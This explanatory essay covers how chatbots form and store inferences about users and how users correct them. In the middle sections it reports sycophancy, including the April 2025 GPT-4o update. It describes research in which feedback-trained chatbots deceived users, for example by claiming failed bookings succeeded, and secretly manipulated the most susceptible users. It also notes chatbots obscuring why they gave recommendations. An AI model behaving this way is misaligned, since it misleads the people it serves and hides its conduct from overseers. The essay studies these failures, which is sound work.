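ChatGPT's newer memory keeps revising its summary as it takes in more chats, so a user's correction may not last. OpenAI explains how to enter a correction but doesn't promise that later revisions will keep it. Users can also mark a source behind an answer as not relevant, which would suit someone who doesn't dispute what she wrote months ago but doesn't want the assistant to bring it up now.

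By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health or religious beliefs. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users who allow it to do so get a notice each time it saves something sensitive. This could make corrections more accurate, because users who see the notice right away can check the note while they still remember what they meant, instead of having to reconstruct it months later. It is unclear whether burnout would trigger the notice, since the World Health Organization classes it as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition.

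### How much there is to correct

How much work these controls create for users depends on how freely the model guesses. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured this with a benchmark called MirageBench. They assembled 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and showed the models only three facts about each one, typically an occupation and a hobby or two. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the user, describing the user's apartment, and identifying what stresses the user most. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim about the user into one of four classes:

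- *Grounded*: it restates one of the three facts.
- *Reasonable*: it follows from them by one common-sense step.
- *Stereotype*: it rests on what people in that job or group are supposedly like.
- *Fabricated*: nothing in the three facts supports it.

Claims in the last two classes count as unsupported. Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, each model's share of unsupported claims was between 35% and 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the highest. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported.

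The question about stress comes closest to asking about an inner state. About 40% of the claims in those answers were unsupported, and only 22% restated something the user had revealed. The share of unsupported claims was highest for the apartment question (58%) and lowest for the gift question (27%), where models could rely on a stated hobby.

These figures include claims that happened to match the fictional user's full profile, so they are not error rates. The judge counted such claims as unsupported because the model could not have known they were true. The tasks also encourage invention, since nobody can write a letter of recommendation from three facts about someone's job and hobbies without making things up. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to its evidence, the judge faulted only 0.7% to 4.6% of the results. The models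 mostly kept to the evidence when asked for inferences, but not when writing something for the user.

This probably explains why the MirageBench figures are so much worse than those for real ChatGPT memories. In the collection that Dash and colleagues studied, a rating model classed 9% of entries as weakly supported or worse. Writing a short note about what someone said is closer to listing inferences than to writing a dating profile. But the MirageBench figures matter if an assistant later treats its own drafts as information about the user. An invented line in a letter of recommendation could then become a note that the user has to find and correct.

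Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot to track inferences over time. Each model talked with a fictional user for eight rounds and updated a memory profile after each round. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. The five models that accumulated inferences fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them from one round to the next. At those rates, between 70% and 97% of the inferences made in the first round would remain after the eighth.

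The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described their first trip to a big city for fun.

The pilot is weak evidence about commercial products. It used only two fictional users, and the prompt told the models to keep earlier attributes, so some accumulation was inevitable. Even so, two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano, replaced most of their inferences from one round to the next. The pilot also didn't test explicit corrections, such as "that note is wrong". These are easier for a model to act on than a remark that only gives it a reason to revise a note, such as a user mentioning her first trip to a city. But many real corrections are indirect. The woman might never open her memory settings and just mention in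 April that she slept well and enjoyed the week.

If models could find their own bad guesses, users would have less to correct. Sun and colleagues had each model review its answers and label the unsupported claims. These reviews were moderately good at identifying a model's worse answers (AUC from 0.58 to 0.83), so a developer could use them to decide which notes to drop or show the user first. However, the reviews didn't show which models guess least. Qwen3-8B labelled only 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge labelled 49%. Models that reported fewer problems tended to have more of them, but with only 12 models this pattern could be due to chance.

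### Reading and changing the model's internal picture of a user

Stored notes are only part of the user model. Even with memory switched off, a chatbot adapts to the user, based on information that exists only as numbers inside the network. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found a way to show users some of this information and let them change it. They looked inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, for information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

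A language model processes text through a series of layers. At every layer, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. To find out whether these numbers contain a user's gender, for example, the researchers went through these steps:

1. They had language models write conversations between an assistant and a user with an assigned attribute, such as a woman. They wrote 13,900 conversations in all, because real ones with reliable labels were hard to get.
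2. They gave each conversation to LLaMa2Chat and added the start of a sentence, "I think the gender of this user is".
3. They recorded the activations at the end of that phrase, 5,120 numbers at each layer.
4. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the assigned attribute from those numbers.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ the list of learned weights, the probability that the user has the attribute is

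$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Using the best layer for each attribute, the probes classified 94% to 98% of the invented conversations correctly, including only conversations that they had not seen in training.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and looked at whether the answers changed. They trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, and used each probe's weights as a direction $v$ that points towards "male", say, or "older adult". While the model was writing its answer, they repeatedly shifted the activations in that direction at ten of its layers:

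$$x' = x + N v$$

$N$ sets the strength of the push and was 8 in these tests. The tests used 30 questions for each attribute, with answers that might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with opposite settings of the attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. The model therefore does use something close to what the probes read.

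Some effects were worse than a change of style. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user could hardly guess that the chatbot had given her a false answer because of an inference about her income.

The team built these tools into a chatbot called TalkTuner. A panel beside the chat shows the model's estimate for each user attribute with a confidence percentage. Each estimate starts as "unknown". The user can set an attribute to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

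### Nineteen people and a dashboard

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 19 people. Each person asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat window for one task, the panel without controls for another, and the full version for the third. The researchers compared the panel's estimates with participants' reports about themselves, except for socioeconomic status, which they had not asked about.

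After six turns, the estimates were right 78% of the time. Eight of the 19 participants were surprised that the model had such a picture of them or that it was so accurate. But every participant was an adult with at least a college degree, and 11 were women, so guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right about 86% of the time. The result shows that the chatbot formed a picture of users from very little information, but not that the picture was a good one. The estimates were also less accurate for women (59% across all turns) than for men (70%).

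Even when the panel's estimates were wrong, they explained what the chatbot was doing. One man had never mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman. In cases like this, the probe correctly reads the model's mistaken estimate of the person. Without the panel, the man could have rejected each dress and never learned which assumption to correct.

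On average, participants rated their wish to use the controls at 6 out of 7, but they didn't use them only to correct mistakes. Many tried other identities to see how the answers changed, and three found that they got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A fourth participant, a woman, also got better answers that way, and was sad that they came from a setting that didn't match who she was. A developer who recorded her final setting as a correction would have stored a false statement about her, even though she understood the system well.

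The method would be harder to apply to burnout. Participants could check the panel against their own age and gender, and the researchers could score it against the same facts. The researchers also trained the probes on invented users. A model asked to play a burnt-out employee will probably write a stereotype, so a probe trained on those conversations might miss people who hide their exhaustion behind cheerful messages. The controls could still help someone who wanted the assistant to stop treating her as burnt out, whether or not she was.

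### When stating the facts isn't enough

Most users have no such panel, so they can only change what the model has inferred about them by telling it the facts. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández tested whether this works. They wrote conversations containing stereotyped cues about a user, such as interests people associate with a particular group. To see what the models inferred from these cues, they examined the models' activations and their answers to questions about the user.

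The models inferred demographic attributes from the cues. For several groups, the inference persisted even when the user explicitly said they belonged to a different group. The researchers could largely correct this by using a linear probe to push the activations towards the identity the user had stated.

This result shows how a correction can have too little effect even when it is in the conversation. A language model works from the whole conversation, so "I'm a man" is one of many pieces of text that affect its activations. It doesn't replace the earlier hints the way a new entry in a form's gender field replaces the old one. The statement should outweigh any number of hints, but nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will.

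Users can't reliably check a chatbot's inference by asking the chatbot about it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025), Anjali Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots' recommendations were affected by users' identities, whether users stated them or only hinted at them. When asked, the chatbots' answers generally obscured this influence. A user who asks "did you suggest this because you think I'm burnt out?" may get a reassuring but inaccurate answer.

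These experiments concern demographic attributes, which users nearly always state correctly. When a user denies being burned out, it is sometimes reasonable for a model to still give weight to other evidence, but it should do so because that evidence is strong. If a model can't reliably accept a man's statement of his own gender, there is little reason to trust it to weigh a denial of burnout sensibly.

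### Why a deleted inference can come back

Suppose the woman deletes "feels burnt out at work" from her assistant's memory. The model inferred this from other text, and deleting the note doesn't delete that text or stop the model from drawing the same conclusion again.

The model can make the same inference again in several ways. If the assistant can still search her old chats, it may find the March messages when she asks for help with a difficult email. It may also combine other notes, such as "works late most evenings" and "has stopped going to choir", and draw the same conclusion. Even if she deletes everything, her next few messages may be enough, for example if she writes at 11 p.m. and asks for the shortest possible reply to her manager. The model learned what such messages tend to mean from its training data, and a user's memory settings don't change what it learned.

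Claude's default rule against storing sensitive subjects has the same limit. It keeps a conclusion about someone's health out of the notes, but the model can still draw that conclusion during a conversation and adjust its answer. TalkTuner's controls do act on that process, by shifting the model's activations for the current answer. They don't change the model itself, so the original inference can return as soon as the user turns them off.

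A written correction has an advantage over deleting the assistant's note. If the assistant stores "she reports that she was tired for a week in March and is not burnt out", the model will process that sentence alongside any other evidence that suggests burnout. If the user deletes the note instead, the model has only the suggestive evidence and no record that she disagreed. But a written correction doesn't help someone who deleted the note for privacy.

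Summaries can also lose the correction. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Bensal and colleagues that a system compressing conversations into memory can preserve a misconception and discard the context that clarified it. In the burnout case, a summary might keep "burnout" as the topic of a long conversation and drop the one line where she denied it. Storing the denial in the same sentence as the disputed claim makes this less likely.

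### How feedback becomes a reward

A correction can also affect people other than the one who made it. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. OpenAI's help page does not specify what part corrections play in this.

In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a message $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and developers adjust the scores until they fit the formula

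$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big)$$

If people nearly always choose one answer over another, it gets a much higher score. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model.

Users can supply similar information without comparing answers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, and a reward model can learn to predict that rating. A developer can also have a language model classify a reply such as "no, I was only tired" as a sign of dissatisfaction and count it against the previous answer.

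Here is how this could go wrong, with invented numbers. The woman has denied being burnt out, and the chatbot can either agree that she was only tired or gently point out that she has mentioned dreading Monday six times since March. The main reward model scores the second answer at 0.7 and the first at 0.6. A model of thumbs-up ratings prefers agreement, giving it 0.7 and the reminder 0.5. If the developer adds the thumbs-up score with a weight of $w$, the totals are

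$$\text{agree: } 0.6 + 0.7w \qquad \text{remind: } 0.7 + 0.5w$$

Once $w$ exceeds 0.5, training favours agreeing with the user. This can happen even if the reward model predicts ratings perfectly, because a user who is right about being only tired and a user who is in denial may both give the agreeable answer a thumbs-up. If inferences about burnout are correct in half of disputes, a chatbot that always accepts the user's correction will be wrong in that half and still get the best ratings.

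This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophancy*. According to the review of earlier work in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), Sharma and colleagues (2024) found it across assistants trained with human feedback and traced it partly to the human preferences used in their training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

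*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI in May 2025, describes the best-known case. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

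The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, according to OpenAI, though the company had no evidence that it generally did so.

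OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the model. Asking whether users like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because sycophancy consists of pleasing users.

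This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. But it shows that feedback from ordinary users can help change how a model behaves towards everyone, even though a person who gives a thumbs-down to an unwelcome remark about her mood may only want that one answer to change.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

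Experiments with simulated users suggest that stronger training on user feedback can lead to behavior worse than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained to get good ratings from users played by other language models. The settings included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, and advice about risky actions. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this raised their ratings. In the booking task, for instance, a chatbot could get a better rating by pretending a failed booking had succeeded.

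The researchers then made only a small share of users easy to influence. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who inspected a random sample of conversations would probably see little wrong. The finding also shows that an accurate user model can be dangerous, because the chatbots had to infer which users were susceptible before exploiting them.

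Williams and colleagues tried mixing in more safety training and having another model filter out bad answers before training on the rest. These remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The users were simulated and the researchers decided how vulnerable they would be, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in real products. They do show that a chatbot can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, if its training rewards good ratings from people who give them for the wrong reasons.

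Users' written replies might be a better source of feedback than thumbs ratings because they can explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi searched two large collections of real chatbot conversations for replies that contained feedback, such as a complaint or a request for clarification, and trained models on what the users had asked for. This improved the models' answers to short test questions written by people, but not to longer and more complex ones. How useful the feedback was also depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request.

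One likely reason is that a complaint can have many causes. The answer may have been wrong, the question may have been unclear, or the user may have changed her mind about what she wanted. If she says "no, I was only tired", the developer also can't check whether this is true. A cautious developer could still use the reply to correct how the assistant treats this one user, and leave it out of training.

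### What models do when a user disagrees

Older chatbots often gave in when a user objected. Alnasser and colleagues cite an experiment by Laban and colleagues (2024) in which models changed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "are you sure?" and became less accurate on average.

Alnasser and colleagues' own study, from September 2026, found a more complicated pattern. They had 14 models answer 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, then challenged each answer with prepared objections in mild, medium and strong versions. Some objections disputed the claim ("That's completely false"), while others attacked its evidence, the model's competence or the model's right to give advice. Another language model classified the 32,340 replies.

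| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| The model kept it | 65.0% |
| The model softened it | 18.4% |
| The model dropped it | 15.1% |
| The model replaced it with another | 1.5% |

The models typically kept their original claim while also validating the user. They apologised, praised the objection or expressed agreement in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2%. A third of replies contained an explicit apology. The models kept their claim in 59% of those, only slightly less often than in replies without an apology (68%).

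The models apologized more often as the objections got stronger, 23% of the time after mild ones and 42% after strong ones. The strong objections contained no more evidence than the mild ones, so the models were responding to the tone. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Larger or newer models were not consistently less likely to drop their claims.

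The exact percentages are uncertain. Two human experts who classified the same replies often disagreed about whether a model had kept its claim or softened it, and the judging model had similar trouble. Agreement was better on the simpler question of whether the model had kept or dropped the claim.

If the woman writes "I'm not burnt out" and the assistant replies "You're right, I'm sorry", she may reasonably assume that it has changed its view and its notes. Alnasser and colleagues did not test memory, but their results show that an apology is poor evidence that anything has changed. She would have to open the memory settings to see whether the notes were corrected.

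The study mostly tested claims about the world, not about the user. When someone objects that London is not the capital of the United Kingdom, the objection gives the model no reason to change its answer. About 96% of the models' initial answers to factual questions were correct, so keeping them was usually right. But someone who says "I'm not burnt out" has information that the model lacks, so the objection should normally change the model's assessment at least a little. A chatbot could therefore do very well in this study and still be too resistant to corrections about people's feelings. If developers make a model defer more to users about their feelings, it may also become more likely to abandon correct factual answers when users object.

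The study's questions asking for health advice come closest to a personal dispute. In 57% of replies to these, the models referred the user to someone else, such as a doctor, instead of insisting or giving in. A referral is sensible when a user disputes a dose of medicine, but when the dispute is over a note about a tired week in March, the assistant must still decide what to write down.

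## Why do people accept wrong inferences about themselves?

If a user never objects to the note "feels burnt out at work", her assistant may treat her silence as agreement, though she may never have opened the settings. Most of the MovieLens users who could edit their summaries changed nothing, which could mean that they approved of every sentence or never looked.

A user's failure to object is only weak evidence that a note is right. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assistant writes 100 notes about users, of which 80 are right. Users object to 30% of the wrong notes and, by mistake or for privacy, to 5% of the right ones. They therefore contest 6 wrong notes and 4 right ones. Of the 90 notes that remain, 76 are right, which is 84%, only slightly higher than the original 80%. A developer who counted every uncontested note as confirmed would report an accuracy of 90%.

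Explicit agreement is stronger evidence, but only if people would have disagreed with a wrong note. They may fail to do so for several reasons:

- They trust the machine's judgment more than their own.
- The statement is so vague that it fits almost anyone.
- Correcting it takes more effort than it seems to be worth.
- The inference has changed how they feel, or how they interpret what they feel.

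### Trust in the machine

People can trust a reading of their emotions that contains no information. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent emotional events. A gauge on the screen moved as they wrote, and the researchers told them that an algorithm was judging how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. The median participant rated the gauge's accuracy 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

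Many participants tested the gauge without discovering that it didn't work. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw it rise both times, and concluded that it had learned that family and trust are good. Others made excuses for its errors, such as "I did not give it enough to work with". Three seemed to believe that it could detect how they really felt, beyond what they wrote. One of them admitted that the text alone deserved a nearly neutral score, but thought the gauge's very negative score might reflect a hard week.

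The median rating is a poor guide to how most people would react, because the sample was tiny and the team was still adjusting the system during the first four sessions. But the comments show how someone can examine a worthless reading in good faith and still endorse it.

Warshaw and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, found similar trust in judgments of lasting traits. They showed 18 people profiles of their personality and values that a program had computed from their social media posts. Participants found the profiles "creepily accurate". They could edit the profiles but felt unqualified to change much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. According to Springer and colleagues, people hesitated to make changes even when they disagreed with a profile or thought it made them look bad. One participant said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says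 I am."

The MovieLens users who edited their summaries were much bolder. People probably feel like experts on their own taste in films, whereas a personality profile based on psychological surveys sounds like a matter for specialists. The woman's response to a note about burnout could depend on its wording. She may feel free to say what she thinks about "tired of her job" but feel that she needs a qualification to disagree with "shows signs of occupational burnout."

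In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested whether showing people how a system works corrects misplaced trust. They used a version of the gauge that did analyse the text, trained on 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. Its readings were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One display showed only the overall reading, while the other also coloured each word to show whether the model treated it as positive or negative.

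The colours tended to reassure people who thought the gauge was behaving oddly, because they could now see a reason for the reading. People who already thought they understood the gauge tended to notice its mistakes and lose confidence in its accuracy. An explanation can persuade someone to accept a reading that she was right to doubt. Most proposals for contestability require explanations, on the assumption that they help people find errors, but for some users they may have the opposite effect.

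### One signal with two meanings

Skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats, so a skin-conductance sensor can detect arousal. Like a heart-rate monitor, though, it can't show whether the feeling is pleasant. Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, used this ambiguity to test how much a label matters. They gave 64 people feedback from such a sensor. They described the signal to some as a sign of being "alert and engaged" and to others as a sign of being "stressed", and gave a control group no interpretation.

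In one experiment, participants' judgments of their own emotions shifted significantly towards the label they had been given. They described ways of testing the device but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed it had privileged information about their emotions. The two labels, stressed and alert, don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can be both. But the sensor gave no reason to prefer either one, so participants were taking the difference from the researchers' description. The experiment had only 64 people across three versions, so it is better evidence that labels have an effect than of how large the effect is.

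Many people want an emotion tracker because they are unsure what they feel. Hollis and colleagues surveyed 188 people and found that many expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively. Among those who wanted a device to track their emotions, 63% wanted it mainly to understand themselves better or to see how their emotions related to other things, according to Hollis's dissertation, *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (2018). One respondent wrote that they sometimes couldn't identify their own emotions, and someone who buys a tracker for that reason is unlikely to reject what it infers.

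The dissertation also reports a follow-up experiment that helps show which part of a description has this influence. In it, 139 students took a difficult maths test while holding a sensor that measured their skin conductance, and a smartwatch vibrated whenever it rose. Hollis told all of them that a vibration meant stress, but varied what they heard about the device's purpose. One group heard that it was meant to reduce stress, a second heard the same and also got a breathing exercise, a third heard that it was meant to improve self-knowledge, and a fourth heard nothing about its purpose.

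Anxiety rose by an average of about 5 points on a scale from 10 to 40, with no significant difference between the groups ($p = 0.245$). The groups also gave almost identical ratings of how stressed they had felt. Changing the stated purpose of the device apparently had much less effect than changing the meaning of its signal, though the two experiments differed in other ways too. The follow-up can't show whether the vibrations made students more anxious, because every group received them and had to take the test.

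In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, participants trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt. Readings that suggested they were worse than they felt still sometimes worried them. Better readings cheered some people up, but a few felt that the watch was dismissing their negative emotions. If certainty protects people from wrong inferences, they should be more likely to accept a wrong label such as "burnt out" than one such as "furious", because few people are sure where tiredness ends and burnout begins.

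### Statements that fit almost anyone

A person can also agree with an inference because it is true of nearly everyone. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what he said were individual personality sketches based on a test they had taken. They all received the same text, much of it from an astrology book. It told them, for example, that they were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

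The students weren't necessarily wrong to agree, because most of the statements probably did apply to them. Their mistake was to treat this as a sign that the test had worked. One participant who used the random gauge reasoned similarly about a week of mixed events, which almost any reading can be made to fit. Two of the three events the participant described were very positive and one was negative, so the participant first called the reading somewhat inaccurate, then decided it was "rather accurate" after all.

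Language models can easily produce such statements. More users would agree with "sometimes feels drained by work" than with "feels burnt out at work", so a developer who selected notes by how often users accept them would end up with many like the first. These notes would be harmless but nearly useless for deciding how to treat a particular person.

A developer can check for this by occasionally showing volunteers a note written about someone else. If people accept 85% of the notes about themselves and 80% of the notes about strangers, only 5 percentage points of that agreement depend on the notes being about them. The comparison also helps detect trust in the machine, since a person who defers to the system will accept the notes about strangers too.

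### The effort of correcting

Some people know that an inference is wrong but don't correct it. In *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022) presented 368 people with hypothetical cases in which social media platforms drew conclusions about who they were. Respondents strongly wanted to see these conclusions and said they would correct wrong ones, but they showed no clear motivation to manage them. They also cared more about privacy than accuracy.

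These answers conflict less than they seem to, because correcting one glaring error takes a moment, while managing a profile means checking it repeatedly. The ChatGPT users who donated their memories had about 32 entries each. At half a minute per entry, a user would need about 16 minutes to review them, and would have to return whenever the assistant added more. The review might only get her slightly better emails. She has even less reason to bother if the profile only determines which advertisements she sees, and someone who wants privacy may not want to give the platform a more accurate profile.

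The survey probably overstates how many people would make corrections, because saying you would fix an error takes little effort. People also have to notice the error first, and the choice blindness experiments suggest they often don't.

Resignation, like laziness, can lead people to accept wrong inferences. Participants in the study by Warshaw and colleagues disliked sharing their profiles in many situations but felt that refusing would be socially risky. They said they would share the profiles anyway and showed signs of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying to control something because they believe they can't. An employee whose company uses software to estimate her motivation might likewise leave a wrong estimate in place because she expects an objection to count against her.

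### When the inference changes the person

Feedback about a person's body can change the state it is supposed to reflect. *Boostmeup* describes a smartwatch that vibrates like a heartbeat at a rate its designers choose. In an experiment with 72 people, those who felt a slow beat during high-pressure maths tests became less anxious and did better. Their heart rate variability, which tends to be higher when people are calm, also rose, so the change wasn't only in how anxious they said they were. The watch didn't label their feelings, so the result doesn't show that a written label would have a similar effect.

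Feedback can also make people feel worse. Hollis cites an experiment by MacLean and colleagues (2013) in which people who received feedback about their stress reported more stress than people who received no feedback. Their reports alone don't show whether they were more stressed or just more likely to call what they felt "stress".

The second possibility matters for the burnout note. Suppose the woman sleeps badly one Sunday and feels dull on Monday. She would have blamed the bad night before, but after reading the note she may count the same dullness as a symptom of burnout. A user may start to interpret their feelings through an inference even if they doubt it. *Mental AI* (Kim, 2026) cites field research on apps that predict menstrual cycles, whose users sometimes used the predictions to make sense of their experiences even when they considered the predictions faulty.

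There is little direct evidence that language models' descriptions of users change how those users describe themselves. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes fairly close, finding that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards personal concerns. But it studied interaction in general, not the effect of telling people what their values are. Kim also discusses experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025), in which biased AI outputs altered people's later perceptual, emotional and social judgments, and people could underestimate how much the AI had influenced them. It is not yet known whether this extends to people's judgments about themselves.

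The people Engelmann and colleagues surveyed did not strongly believe that social media profiles could shape how they saw themselves. This is only weakly reassuring, because people are often wrong about what influences them, as the stockings experiment showed.

People do resist some descriptions of themselves. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) tested an AI system that rewrote people's statements about themselves from a more constructive perspective. Participants compared the rewritten text with their situation and their sense of who they were. Their ratings of how well the text represented their current self fell by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale, though they found the new version closer to the person they hoped to become. The system deliberately changed what they had written, which made the mismatch easy to notice. A note presented as a neutral summary may meet less resistance.

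### Why growing agreement doesn't prove growing accuracy

If an inference can change the person, it can also change the evidence that developers use to check it. Kim calls this *post-deployment criterion endogeneity*, meaning that a deployed system's output helps produce the standard against which people judge it. The problem is worst for self-reports, since a person has to interpret her feelings to answer a question about her anxiety. A system's treatment of her could also change her body temperature, but the thermometer reading wouldn't depend on which words she had learned to use for her feelings.

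Here is an invented example. A model labels 50 users "anxious" and another 50 "calm", without showing them the labels. When the developer asks how they feel, 30 of the first group say they are anxious and 35 of the second say they are calm. The model therefore agrees with 65 of the 100 users. A month later, the developer asks again. The result depends on what the assistant has done in the meantime:

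| What happens during the month | Agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|
| The labels stay hidden and nobody's answer changes | 65% |
| The assistant shows the labels, and 15 people who had disagreed with theirs now agree | 80% |
| The assistant keeps the labels hidden but helps 15 of the 30 people who had said they were anxious to feel calm | 50% |

The model made the same 100 inferences in every row, and 65 of them matched what people said at the time. In the second row, the developer might announce that accuracy has risen by 15 percentage points. In the third, the assistant has done the most good, but the model appears to have become worse. Kim makes the same point in a shorter essay, *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, with a system that correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from other people and then helps her avoid it.

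Of the 15 people who came to agree with their labels, some may have trusted the model, some may have grown tired of saying no, and some may really have become more anxious or calmer. The 80% figure is the same in each case. If the developer then trains a new model on their latest answers, the model will learn from them as though they were independent evidence of how people feel.

Kim also distinguishes these changes from changes in how other people treat the person. If an employer gives the woman easier work because of the burnout note, her record will soon contain fewer demanding projects. A manager may then read the record as confirmation that she can't cope, even if she rejected the note from the start and feels well.

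Kim's account is a theoretical argument that draws on evidence from several fields, and no single study has yet demonstrated the whole loop. But it leads to practical tests. A developer could generate labels for all users, show them to a randomly chosen half, and later ask both halves the same questions. In the example, if agreement stayed at 65% among users who didn't see their labels and reached 80% among those who did, showing the labels would account for the difference. A clinician who didn't know the labels could also assess both groups.

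Such an experiment would separate the effect of showing a label from the accuracy of the model, but it wouldn't reveal whether people's feelings had changed or only their descriptions of them. Letting some users object could help researchers estimate how far people are just going along with the system. If users who can easily reject a label move towards it less than users who can't, some of the second group probably agreed because they had no easy way to say no.

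## Why do people reject inferences that are right?

Suppose the woman in the burnout example is burnt out, but tells her assistant that she was only tired that week. She may not want it to keep a note about her health. She may want to look like someone who copes, perhaps even to herself. She may expect the assistant to leave the ambitious project out of her plan if she agrees with the note. Or she may have an illness that she can't recognise or doesn't dare to admit. In all of these cases, a developer who treats her reply as evidence of a bad inference will be wrong.

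People can have several of these motives at once, but what helps depends on the motive. Hiding the note from everyone else would give someone who wants privacy one less reason to deny it, but it wouldn't help someone who can't tell that she is exhausted.

### Accurate but unwelcome

The clearest evidence on privacy comes from a study by Monteiro and colleagues, published in May 2026. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users spent about 15 minutes exploring what the researchers' software had inferred from their own chats. Each then chose one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as goals, relationships and psychological traits. From the rest of each category, the software added the inference it rated most sensitive. The participants rated these inferences on five-point scales. There were 215 rather than 216 because one person had only one inference about relationships.

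They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and another 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate. Their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5, and they reported much more interest than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and not always because it was wrong:

| Participants' rating | Inferences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 | A single request became a habit; a detail in a pasted job description became a fact about the applicant |
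| Accurate but uncomfortable | 15 | Legal records related to gender identity; unpublished research plans |

Participants also rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to have. One accepted the software's inference about her planning habits but couldn't see why a chatbot would need it. Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

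Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average comfort rating of 1.7) than with intrusive inferences they had expected (3.2). When one participant saw an inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She was upset because the software could work this out from what she had typed, not because she thought the inference was wrong.

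Some participants wanted an accurate inference restricted rather than corrected, and participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use it. Their average comfort rating was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve their conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on their behalf.

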